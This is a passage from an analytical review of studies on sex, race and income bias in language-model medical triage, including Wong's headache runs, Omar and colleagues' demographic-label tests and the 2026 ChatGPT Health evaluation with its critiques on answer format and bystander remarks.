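Wong also points to how often the models mentioned a mass. For 25-year-old men, Claude mentioned one in 29 of 30 runs and sent 29 to the emergency room. The paper doesn't give Claude's figure for women of that age, so we can't tell whether mentioning a mass explains the difference in its referrals. It evidently doesn't explain Gemini's referrals. Gemini mentioned a mass for 87% of 25-year-old women and referred none of them, but it mentioned one for 73% of 65-year-old women and referred 90%. GPT mentioned a mass for 17% of 38-year-old men and 13%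 of women of that age, a difference of one run, while its referrals differed by six.

The counting method is part of the problem. A script searched the diagnosis field for words such as "idiopathic" or "tumor", so an answer that read "probably IIH, but rule out a tumor" would count under both headings. In at least 26 of 30 runs for young women, Gemini's diagnosis mentioned both conditions, so the word "substitution" suggests a more complete replacement than the data show. The order of the two diagnoses, or the doubt attached to each, may matter more than whether both appear. Wong has published the raw answers, so others could check whether they do.

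The gap disappears at 65, but this supports the mechanism less than it seems to, because Claude and GPT sent every 65-year-old to the emergency room, so no difference between the sexes could appear. Still, this pattern fits a base-rate explanation better than the pattern Young and Matthews found in an older Gemini model, which disadvantaged older women most across all kinds of complaint.

The format of the answer may have helped the diagnosis influence the advice. A language model writes its answer in order, and each word affects the ones after it. The prompt asked for the diagnosis before the action, so the model had already written "IIH" when it chose an action. The reasoning came last and can't have influenced the choice. Asking for the action first, or giving both patients the same diagnosis and changing only the sex, would show how much the diagnosis contributes, but Wong did neither.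 The runs are good evidence that sex changed the advice and sometimes the diagnosis, but much weaker evidence that the change in diagnosis caused the change in advice.

### Anxiety in place of a heart attack

In chest pain, the diagnosis that could make a woman's case seem less urgent is anxiety or a panic attack, as in Babylon's app. Krieger and colleagues found four cases where GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic higher for the woman, and the shifts were mostly small.

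| True diagnosis | Average rank of anxiety or panic, woman | Average rank, man |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 6.48 | 8.06 |
| Atrial flutter | 5.73 | 6.38 |
| Heart muscle disease | 9.13 | 10.18 |
| Non-ST-elevation infarction | 9.94 | 10.39 |

Anxiety moved furthest up the list of diagnoses in the case of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but GPT-4o still ranked the correct diagnosis at or near the top for both sexes (an average rank of 1.25 for the woman and 1.05 for the man). In the infarction case, anxiety was near the bottom of the list or absent for both. The study didn't test how soon GPT-4o would tell the patient to seek care, so it is unknown whether this shift in emphasis would have changed the advice.

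Other evidence has similar gaps. Tsintsiper and colleagues asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses in 50 cases where the patient's sex should not have mattered. The male and female lists contained different diagnoses in 58% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for ChatGPT. Some of these differences must be chance, but the researchers did not compare two batches of answers for the same sex to see how many. Raising the setting that controls randomness cut the overlap between ChatGPT's male and female lists from 0.76 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 means identical contents. The researchers also did not measure urgency.

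A model can also attribute possible heart symptoms to anxiety without any cue from the patient's sex. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) quotes a patient with ischemic heart disease who has chest tightness and asks if it is "really anxiety". The model replied that the symptoms were "very consistent with anxiety" and listed warning signs that would justify emergency care. Clinicians marked this as a triage mistake because the model should have advised immediate care rather than making it depend on those signs. The patient suggested anxiety first, so the model may have repeated that suggestion. No published audit seems to have tested whether models suggest reflux instead of a heart attack more often for women.

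### One message and one author

Wong's experiment used a single message, so, like the 200-run test of ChatGPT 3.5, it can't show how the models would treat other patients. Wong writes that the models reproduce a documented human bias, but the studies cited concern women's pain, heart disease and minor strokes, and no clinicians triaged this message, so there is no human gap for this headache to compare with the models' gap. The models were also smaller versions, and the larger ones from the same companies might behave differently.

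The models also had to answer immediately. Wong suggests that the gap might shrink in a conversation, where a model could ask about weight or medicines, but the model might not ask. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test on 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models recognized that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when given a complete history, and in only 13.8% when given a fifth of it. They also cite research in which prompting a model to collect more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%, while structured interviews with 13,917 people improved it.

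No independent replication seems to have appeared. Wong has turned the experiment into TriageBench, a public test on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. It uses the same headache and reports the same 90-point gap for Claude. It scores only whether a model's advice is consistent, not whether it is correct. TriageBench also varies the language of the message. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room in 33% of runs in French and none in Japanese, a larger difference than its gap between 25-year-old men and women.

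## Race, housing and income in emergency recommendations

A triage note can state a patient's race, and a person typing at home may mention losing an apartment or having no insurance. In the largest published test, labeling a patient "Black" or "unhoused" made the models' advice slightly more urgent. A model that had learned nurses' habits would have rated Black patients as less urgent than white patients with similar complaints, as nurses have done. The models also recommended fewer tests for patients with low incomes.

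### Nine models and four questions

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave 500 emergency cases to GPT-4o and eight open models. They published a larger version of the study in Nature Medicine in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, it used 1,000 cases, half real and half synthetic, in 32 versions each and produced more than 1.7 million answers.

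The 2024 preprint gives more detail on the method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the team left out of the test, wrote all 500 cases. Two physicians checked 200 of them, and fewer than 5% needed changes. Each case appeared once without any label, as a control, and 23 more times with a label such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". The models then answered four multiple-choice questions:

- whether the patient was urgent or non-urgent
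- how much testing the patient needed, from none to advanced imaging such as CT or MRI
- where to treat the patient, from home to intensive care
- whether the patient needed a mental health assessment

In a counterfactual pair, a changed answer doesn't show which version was right, so the published study also used a baseline from physicians. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the differences between groups did not match what doctors would recommend. For a narrower check described in the preprint, Omar and colleagues selected cases in which at least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment only after a label was added. Two physicians found no clinical reason for an assessment in any of these cases.

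### More urgent care, fewer tests

The table shows the significant differences from the control in the preprint when the team combined all nine models.

| Label | Urgency | Testing | Place of treatment | Mental health assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | More urgent | – | Hospital more often | – |
| Unhoused | More urgent | – | Hospital more often | More often |
| Transgender | More urgent | – | Hospital more often | More often |
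| Bisexual, gay or lesbian | – | – | – | More often |
| High-income | – | More advanced | – | – |
| Low-income | – | Less | – | – |

The labels "Black", "unhoused" and "transgender" had a small effect on urgency, raising the share of urgent ratings by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Only two models showed a significant difference when analyzed individually. In Llama 3.1 70B, the urgency score was 0.050 (2.7%) higher for Black patients than for the control. These figures put the control's score at about 1.85, which implies that the team counted "non-urgent" as 1 and "urgent" as 2. If so, the model rated about 85% of unlabeled patients and about 90% of Black patients urgent.

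That result had a p-value of 0.035. With 23 labels and nine models, there were 207 such comparisons, so chance should produce about ten with p below 0.05. The larger study is more convincing. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, notes that the study's patterns held in all nine models and survived correction for multiple comparisons.

In Qwen-2-72B, the high-income label raised the testing score by 0.22 of a step, equivalent to about one patient in five moving up to the next level of test. Housing had its largest effect on the place of treatment in Phi-3.5-mini, where recommendations for unhoused patients shifted 0.23 of a step toward intensive care.

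The labels changed mental health advice far more than anything else, by up to 32 points across the nine models. According to the review, LGBTQIA+ patients in the published study were recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as other groups. That seems inconsistent with the preprint, where the largest increase over the control was 73%. The larger ratio probably compares the models with the physicians, who thought very few of these patients needed an assessment.

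In one of the preprint's examples, a 70-year-old with high blood pressure has severe chest pain spreading to the back, which suggests a tear in the aorta. Most of the models added a mental health assessment when the patient was Black, unhoused, gay, bisexual or transgender. The models answered each question separately and could recommend both the assessment and a CT scan, so this is not quite diagnostic substitution.

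### Against the hospital record

The models do not reproduce the racial gap in urgency ratings seen in hospitals. The Boston nurses had lower odds of rating Black patients as urgent than white patients (odds ratio 0.76), a gap of about six percentage points if 35% of white patients get an urgent rating. The models in the preprint rated Black patients as urgent more often than white patients, by less than two percentage points.

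The two gaps are not measured on the same scale. A choice between "urgent" and "non-urgent" can't show differences between ESI levels 2 and 3, where much of the human disparity lies. A 48-year-old woman with chest pressure, for example, might count as urgent at either level. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using the full scale. With plain prompts, five of the seven models gave Black men a more urgent average rating than white men. GPT-4o-mini averaged 2.58 for Black men and 3.05 for white men. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini rated white men as slightly more urgent.

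Models may still undertriage Black patients despite both results. Young and Matthews kept race the same within each pair, but Gemini-3-Flash's female-to-male undertriage ratio was higher among Black patients (1.46) than among Asian patients (1.14). In 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 favored white patients over Black patients in cases of unstable angina.

On income, the models do resemble real hospitals, where, as Omar and colleagues point out, wealthier patients also get more diagnostic tests. Many missed heart attacks don't show clearly on an ECG, so finding them takes a blood test. If a model correctly tells a poor patient to come in at once but then advises no further testing, a heart attack can still be missed.

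*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 similarly gave several marginalized groups higher urgency but less advanced testing than the control. The abstract reports that GPT-5 flagged some LGBTQIA+ patients for mental health screening in 100% of cases, against 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figures look like the preprint's increases over the control, which were 40.6% for transgender men and 73.3% for unhoused patients. If so, the abstract compares a share of patients with a percentage increase, and the gap between the models may be smaller than it seems.

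### The direction depends on the complaint

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to test ten models on 100 cases from a digestive clinic. The models were again more likely to recommend mental health care for Black unhoused patients (odds ratio 1.63) and low-income patients (1.49).

With dizziness, the pattern reversed. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, collected 2.04 million answers from 12 models, running each combination of case, label and model ten times. The models recommended mental health referrals 7.7 points less often for homeless patients than for the control, and 12.2 points less often for Black transgender women. They recommended brain imaging 4.0 points more often for low-income patients. These models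 differ from the earlier ones, so the change in complaint may not be the only cause of the reversal.

The differences shrank when a case contained clearer diagnostic information, which suggests that labels matter most when the clinical facts don't settle the answer. Labels may matter little in some settings. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, which tested models on dental X-rays, adding demographic details changed the urgency rating in 0.2% of comparisons for GPT-5.4, 0.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

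### Children's triage, label by label

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, published in October 2026, tested ten open models on 352 real visits by children to an emergency department. It reports undertriage and overtriage separately. Each model rated a visit on the ESI scale, then rated it again after the researchers added one phrase about the child's race, language, insurance, home or history. The prompt told the models to ignore such details.

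The table shows the percentage of visits that moved in each direction for Qwen2.5-7B, before and after fine-tuning on about 117,000 cases with nurses' ratings.

| Phrase added | Before: less urgent | Before: more urgent | After: less urgent | After: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Black | 10.5 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Stable housing | 18.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6 | 15.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
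| High-income neighborhood | 14.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Low-income area | 3.1 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| No insurance | 14.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| No substance use | 10.8 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Substance-use disorder | 19.9 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Race made almost no difference. Before fine-tuning, adding the label "Black" moved 37 of the 352 children to a less urgent level and 30 to a more urgent one. Adding "White" moved 31 to a less urgent level and 25 to a more urgent one. The net shift toward less urgent levels was 7 children for "Black" and 6 for "White".

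Housing made a large difference. The model gave more urgent ratings when the added phrase mentioned homelessness than when it mentioned a stable home, which is the opposite of what a bias against poor families would produce. Most phrases in the table made the untuned model's ratings less urgent, so some of each shift probably comes from adding any text at all. The audit had no neutral phrase to measure this effect, so comparing paired phrases is safer than comparing either with the original rating.

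Substance use was an exception. Before fine-tuning, the model undertriaged 19.9% of visits when the patient had a substance-use disorder, nearly twice the rate for no substance use. The model seems to have treated a stigmatized condition as a sign of lower urgency. Fine-tuning reversed that difference.

The other models varied widely. For race and language phrases combined, MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model from Google, shifted toward undertriage in 31.3% of cases and toward overtriage in 9.1%. MedLLaMA2-7B shifted toward undertriage in only 0.6% and toward overtriage in 9.9%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B changed its rating in more than half of cases, rating 21.3% less urgent and 31.5% more urgent. It had given identical answers in five repeated runs, so these shifts came from the added words rather than from chance. On 245 tidier cases written in the style of the ESI handbook, it changed its rating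 in 26.3%, which fits the finding on dizziness that labels have less effect when cases are clearer.

Fine-tuning on nurses' ratings did not give the model a racial gap like the one in hospitals, but that is weak evidence that models don't inherit such gaps. The researchers do not list race or insurance among the fields in their training records, so the model had little chance to learn how nurses responded to either. The results also concern children, who rarely have heart attacks.

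After fine-tuning, a phrase about a busy night or weekend led to undertriage in 10.5% of visits, compared with 6.5% for a phrase about a weekday. Before fine-tuning, the order was reversed (7.1% and 16.5%). The model may have learned nurses' habit of rating patients by the number of free beds, but a separate phrase about crowding led to less undertriage than one about a quiet department, so the result may be an accident of wording.

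### Overcorrection, stereotype or a reaction to any label

Lee and colleagues suspect that the training that follows pretraining overcorrected for prejudice. Omar and colleagues instead blame assumptions in the training text, such as a link between homelessness and severe illness.

Models could rate unhoused patients as more urgent either because they overcorrect or because they repeat ordinary medical practice, so the urgency results cannot separate the two explanations. Test recommendations by income can, because a model that overcorrects should recommend at least as many tests for poor patients as for rich ones, while a model that repeats ordinary practice should recommend fewer. The Nature Medicine study found fewer tests recommended for poor patients, which is evidence against a general preference for disadvantaged patients.

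GPT-5 did show such a preference when it had to choose between two people. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, asked it 30,618 times which of two patients should get a scarce service, such as an early specialist appointment. The prompt said that both had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. Being Black rather than white raised a patient's chance of selection by 16.3 percentage points, and having a high-status job rather than hourly work lowered it by 19.5. Hospitals, by contrast, are known for giving special treatment to donors and prominent people. But such ties are unusual, because the model has only social details to break them. The order of the patients also had a large effect, since GPT-5 chose the first one 76.6% of the time.

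The mental health recommendations look more like stereotyping. Omar and colleagues asked GPT-4o to justify 40 assessments that it recommended only for labeled patients. In 30 cases it cited the patient's group, often arguing that such patients are vulnerable and that doctors overlook their needs. When challenged, it withdrew 20 of those 30 recommendations and four of the other ten. However, Ahsan and Wallace found in the case of race that a model's stated reasons can be incomplete. They also found that a feature for Black patients in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B responded to stigmatizing ideas.

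Some of the effect may come from mentioning sexual orientation at all, whichever group is named. In four of the preprint's five examples, most models also recommended a mental health assessment for patients labeled *heterosexual*. A doctor would rarely record sexual orientation in a note about back pain unless a psychological issue were relevant, so the mention may itself suggest one. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* describes a similar reaction in GPT-4o-mini, where some added details shifted the triage score in the same direction whether the wording was favorable or unfavorable. A study that compared gay patients only with unlabeled ones would count a reaction to any mention of orientation as bias against gay patients.

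The best evidence for overcorrection comes from hiring. According to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a clean test compares a model before and after its later training, with everything else the same. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten such pairs on job candidates. The later training made the advantage for Black candidates about five times as large. Human employers, by contrast, give Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white candidates.

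Some of the growth in the racial advantage may reflect models that had become better at using everything in a profile. Before the later training, they barely responded to candidates' qualifications either, and the weight they gave to education and experience rose three- to sixfold during it. The training also made things worse for disabled candidates, whom the finished models chose 6% less often than others. Wang and colleagues found that, among the safety examples used to train one of the models, Olmo 3, those arguing for equal treatment mentioned disability 40% less often than race. Which groups gain may therefore depend on which ones the examples discuss.

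Later training can also reduce open prejudice while strengthening hidden associations. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after this training. Biased answers to explicit questions about Black people fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, but the rate at which the model paired the word "black" with negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. The second result is harder to interpret because "black" can also mean the color. Still, it shows how a model might rate a Black patient as more urgent when race is stated, yet give a suspicious response to the same patient's note when race is only implied.

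Nobody seems to have published a triage comparison of the same model before and after its later training. The children's audit came close by including both versions of MedGemma-4B, but the earlier version gave the same rating in all five runs for only 3.7% of visits, so the researchers had to leave it out.

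## The 2026 test of ChatGPT Health

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions. One of its stated purposes is to recommend how soon a person should see a clinician, although Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes the company as saying it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Two days later a New York team began testing its triage advice, and in February the team reported that ChatGPT Health had undertriaged 52% of emergencies. The figure drew wide press coverage. It comes from two clinical scenarios, neither about the heart, and later experiments on other models suggest that the format of the answer can raise or lower such a rate considerably.

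### Sixty vignettes in 16 forms

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began with 30 scenarios, from a sore throat to a suspected stroke, and wrote each one twice. One version gave only symptoms and history. The other added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. Each of these 60 vignettes then appeared in 16 forms, covering every combination of four details:

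- the patient was a man or a woman
- the message called the patient Black or did not mention race
- it did or did not include someone else's opinion of the symptoms
- it did or did not mention an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance

The team sent each of the 960 messages once, in a new conversation. ChatGPT Health had to give a short explanation, a confidence level and one of four letters. A meant monitoring at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now. The team instructed it to rely only on the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

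Three physicians set the correct letters from clinical guidelines and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). Half of the vignettes had one correct letter, and the headline results come from these. The other half were borderline, with two neighboring letters acceptable.

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
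| Doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency room now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

ChatGPT Health's confidence was a poor indicator of whether it was right. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their reply to the journal's reviewers that its confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones.

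### Thirty-three answers

The 52% is 33 of 64 answers about an asthma attack and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis (acidic blood caused by a lack of insulin). After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, meningitis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). The table shows how many answers undertriaged the patient.

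| Emergency | Symptoms and history only | With test results and other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, meningitis, anaphylaxis, aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. The patient is 36 and has wheezed for 12 hours, and four uses of an inhaler have only partly helped. In the version with test results, the patient's blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised, which the researchers consider a warning of respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often mentioned that sign, then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

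In the ketoacidosis case, test results made the advice worse. Without them, ChatGPT Health sent all 16 versions of the patient to the emergency room. With them, it did not send five of the 16, in some cases because the patient's potassium and kidney function were reassuring. Similarly, for a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, a banner for a suicide crisis line appeared with all 16 answers when the message gave only symptoms, but with none when it also included normal blood tests, which don't measure suicide risk.

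Most of the 64 answers are near copies of one another, so they are not independent tests. A reviewer pointed out that the system had not faced 960 tests either if the variations hardly changed its output. The same reviewer thought that, with the textbook cases included, "the model performs better than originally presented in emergency cases". Pooling all six emergencies lowers the rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The lower rate is no more authoritative, since both depend on which emergencies the researchers happened to write. The team also ran the textbook cases more than two weeks after the others, possibly on a different version of the system.

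The rate also depends on the physicians' labels. If they had accepted C or D for the asthma patient, only the ketoacidosis case would have required D, and the rate would have been 5 of 32 (16%). But 12 of the borderline scenarios, including appendicitis and a bleeding stomach, allowed either C or D. ChatGPT Health chose C in 73% of its answers to those scenarios, and none of these choices counted as undertriage. If the physicians had required D for all 12, the rate over the 14 scenarios would have been about 70%.

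Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the tool undertriaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, but doesn't mention that there were two such cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the text used to train models contains too few cases at the extremes of urgency. That would explain why the tool overtriaged minor complaints, but not why it triaged every stroke and meningitis case correctly. A better explanation may be that textbooks describe classic emergencies often and clearly, while an attack that is slowly getting worse looks like many milder ones. Nobody has tested either explanation.

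### No heart attack among the cases

The supplementary tables from Ramaswamy and colleagues list 64 answers to cardiac cases with one correct letter, and none was undertriage. But half of those answers could not have been undertriage, because they concern harmless palpitations, for which the correct advice was the least urgent option, monitoring at home.

The other 32 concern a patient with new chest pain on exertion, who should be told to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health never suggested waiting longer. This is mildly reassuring about stable chest pain, but none of the 39 scenarios describes a heart attack. The closest case is an aortic dissection, with sudden tearing pain that spreads to the back, and hardly any doctor would tell that patient to wait.

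Many of the patients whom hospitals miss have a nearly normal ECG, and a woman of 48 with chest pressure and nausea has no single decisive sign. She resembles the asthma patient more than the stroke patient, because the danger is what may happen over the next few hours. It is reasonable to worry that ChatGPT Health would treat her like the asthma patient, but the study doesn't show whether it would. Mount Sinai advises people with chest pain to seek care directly rather than rely on a chatbot.

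### Three answers between the races

The team compared undertriage by race and sex in the 224 answers where the correct letter was C or D. ChatGPT Health undertriaged Black patients in 19 of 112 answers and other patients in 16 of 112. By coincidence, the counts for women and men were also 19 and 16.

The published odds ratio is 1.96 for both comparisons, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53. Pooling the answers gives only about 1.2. The published figure is larger because the researchers estimated the ratio within vignettes, and ChatGPT Health almost always undertriaged some vignettes but never undertriaged most of them. The interval is compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of undertriage. The racial gap that Sax and colleagues found in Californian hospitals falls well within that range.

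All of the racial difference in undertriage comes from one vignette, the ketoacidosis case with test results, where ChatGPT Health undertriaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight others. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 28% of the time. In all the other cases combined, it undertriaged 15 Black patients and 15 others. The asthma vignettes could hardly show a difference, because nearly every version got the same wrong answer.

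If the true rates were 14.3% and 17.0%, reliably detecting the difference would take a much larger test, with about 2,900 independent answers per group in an ordinary two-group comparison. The prompt also never described anyone as white, so the test compared a stated race with no stated race and could not distinguish a reaction to "Black" from a reaction to any racial label.

Ramaswamy and colleagues warn in the abstract that the intervals don't rule out clinically important differences. Later in the paper, though, they credit ChatGPT Health with "resistance to sociodemographic biases" that studies such as the one by Omar and colleagues had found in other models. The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, went further and wrote that the model did not show the biases seen elsewhere. The data don't support that, because they show neither a bias nor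 its absence.

### A friend's opinion

Of the four details, another person's opinion had the clearest effect. In some messages the patient reported false reassurance, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and in others a false alarm. In the borderline cases, ChatGPT Health departed from its baseline letter in 8 of 240 answers (3.3%) without such a remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. The odds ratio was 11.7, with an interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

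The abstract attributes the change to family or friends who played the symptoms down. It says that most shifts were toward less urgent care, but the majority was only 21 of 40. Eight of the 40 shifts happened without any remark, and 30 of the 32 that followed one stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In the cases with one correct letter, undertriage was slightly less common with a remark (15 of 112) than without one (20 of 112), though the difference could be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a bystander's opinion can move a borderline recommendation, but weak evidence that it causes undertriage.

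Stronger evidence comes from a different model. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a reply to the study, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) sent the study's messages about asthma and ketoacidosis, in the versions without test results, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The table shows how many of eight messages led to advice to go to the emergency room.

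| Model and case | No one else's opinion | With someone's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, ketoacidosis | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asthma | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2, ketoacidosis | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2, asthma | 8 | 8 |

The drop from eight to one is unlikely to be due to chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that such remarks don't affect triage in a clear emergency, but in this case they affected Claude Opus, though not GPT-5.2, so only some models have this weakness.

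This matters for heart attacks because people often already have a harmless explanation for their symptoms. A woman may write that her husband blames stress for her symptoms, or that she probably just has reflux. If the model then lowers the urgency, it has adopted a layperson's mistake from the prompt, which can happen without biased training.

The way a patient writes can have a similar effect. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered patients' messages without changing the symptoms, for instance by adding typing errors and extra spaces or by making the wording more hesitant or more dramatic. The models became more likely to advise people to manage at home, and the advice changed differently for women and men. The ChatGPT Health study could not detect such effects because all its messages followed one template, with exact durations and labeled lines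 for symptoms and history, and it did not test other wording.

### One letter or a full answer

The reply by Fraile Navarro and colleagues is mainly about the requirement to answer with a letter. For a first experiment, they wrote 17 cases of their own with the help of language models. They sent one, an asthma attack, to five models 25 times with a choice of four letters and 25 times with no restriction on the answer. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

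| Model | Had to pick a letter | Answered freely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models scored between 0% and 24% with letters and 100% without them, on identical facts. Across all 17 cases, accuracy was modestly higher in a more natural exchange (70.1% against 63.6%), but that comparison also changed the wording and the background instructions.

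An early version of the paper concluded that format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. The researchers then ran a more careful experiment and withdrew the general claim. They gave six models the 60 vignettes published by Ramaswamy and colleagues in four formats, using the versions with no added remark or obstacle. A physician checked that rewriting the cases in a patient's voice had not changed the facts. Language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

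The table covers the four vignettes behind the 52%. Each entry is the number of answers that sent the patient to the emergency room. Where two numbers appear, the two judging models disagreed.

| Case | Original prompt | Original wording, free answer | Patient's voice, free answer | Patient's voice, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with tests | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
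| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with tests | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Undertriage overall | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

This time free-text answers scored worse than letter answers. All the free-text answers to prompts in the patient's voice that were counted as undertriage were scored C, though most of them told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or impossible to take. The scale has no letter for same-day care, so the judging models chose C, "within 24 to 48 hours". Wong's headache experiment had a similar gap, with no option between an appointment and the emergency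 room.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues write that identical advice is scored as C when given in prose and D when given as a letter. Their list of limitations is more careful. Each format produced a new answer, so the models may have given different advice, and the experiment can't separate that from a change in scoring. The experiment shows that the measured rate changes with the format, but not that the models' advice is safe.

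The researchers also asked a physician who did not know the models' scores to review 24 answers, chosen to include difficult ones. The physician rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency room immediately. This gives some support to the 16% figure for ChatGPT Health, though it is the opinion of one doctor, and three doctors had set the labels from guidelines.

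ChatGPT Health did about as well as the six models on the same 60 messages (80.0% within the accepted range, against 81.8%). It undertriaged one of the four emergency messages, the asthma case with test results. The 52% includes 15 other versions of each message, which the researchers did not send to all six models, so the fair comparison is between the six models' 16.7% and ChatGPT Health's one in four.

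*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, a companion study by Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), used three small open models to examine where in a model the answer format takes effect. A simple classifier could tell emergencies from other cases from the activations a model produced while it processed the vignette, with an AUROC of 0.95 or higher whether or not the prompt demanded a letter. The classifier did less well at the point where the model was about to choose its letter, so the information about urgency was present in the model but weaker at that point. Free answers raised accuracy by 16.7 points in the smallest model and lowered it by 10.0 in a larger model of the same family, so no format is neutral.

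A fixed answer format can't by itself explain why a woman and a man with the same symptoms get different advice, since the model chooses from the same letters for both. But the format can hide or exaggerate such a gap. If it pushes nearly every answer to C, the advice will look the same for both sexes. If it leaves the model close to undecided between two letters, a small influence from the patient's sex will be enough to change the answer.

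Instructions can change the results as much as format does. When the researchers told models to act as a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs care, GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy rose from 74.2% to 90.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. They ran each case once with the instruction and twice without it.

### People with a chatbot

OpenAI's objection was similar to the critics'. According to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), a spokesperson said the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT. The free answers collected by Fraile Navarro and colleagues support this in one respect. By an automatic count, 60% made the urgency depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked at least one question. The original prompt ruled out such questions.

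Ramaswamy and colleagues argue the opposite: because their vignettes were complete and orderly, a worried person who leaves things out would probably get worse advice. The disagreement is over whether a conversation recovers more information than patients omit.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a medical scenario as if it were their own and decided what to do. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control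 group.

Ranji describes people giving incomplete information or misreading the answers, and models fixating on a single term or responding differently to similar symptoms. Talking with the chatbot did not make up for what people left out. The control group, which used its usual sources, chose the right care about as often as the people with a chatbot and named a relevant condition more often.

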